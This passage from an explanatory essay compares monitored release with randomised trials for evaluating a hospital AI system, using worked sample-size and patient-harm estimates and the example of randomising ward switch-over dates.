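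Supporters of monitored release can also argue that it tests the system with ordinary staff and workloads and may expose fewer patients to a harmful system than a trial would. Suppose the AI raises harm at the hospital from 2 to 3 per 10,000 orders. If the hospital knows the old rate exactly, it needs about 180,000 orders to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, and about 18 extra patients come to harm in the meantime. A trial has to measure the old rate too, so for the same chance it needs about 390,000 orders in each group, and about 39 extra patients come to harm in the group with the AI.

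But the smaller number depends on the old rate staying the same. If patients are less ill that year, harm might have fallen to 1 per 10,000 without the AI. The hospital would then see a steady rate of 2 and conclude that nothing was wrong, although the AI had doubled the harm. A trial would detect this because both groups would contain the healthier patients.

The two positions can be partly reconciled if an organisation randomises the release itself, as the MASAI researchers did within Sweden's ordinary screening programme. The hospital could similarly randomise the dates on which its wards switch. This works best when harm appears within weeks and the hospital can return to the old arrangement. When harm takes years to appear, as with a missed cancer, many more people may be exposed before anyone can reverse the decision, so the case for a trial before general release is much stronger.
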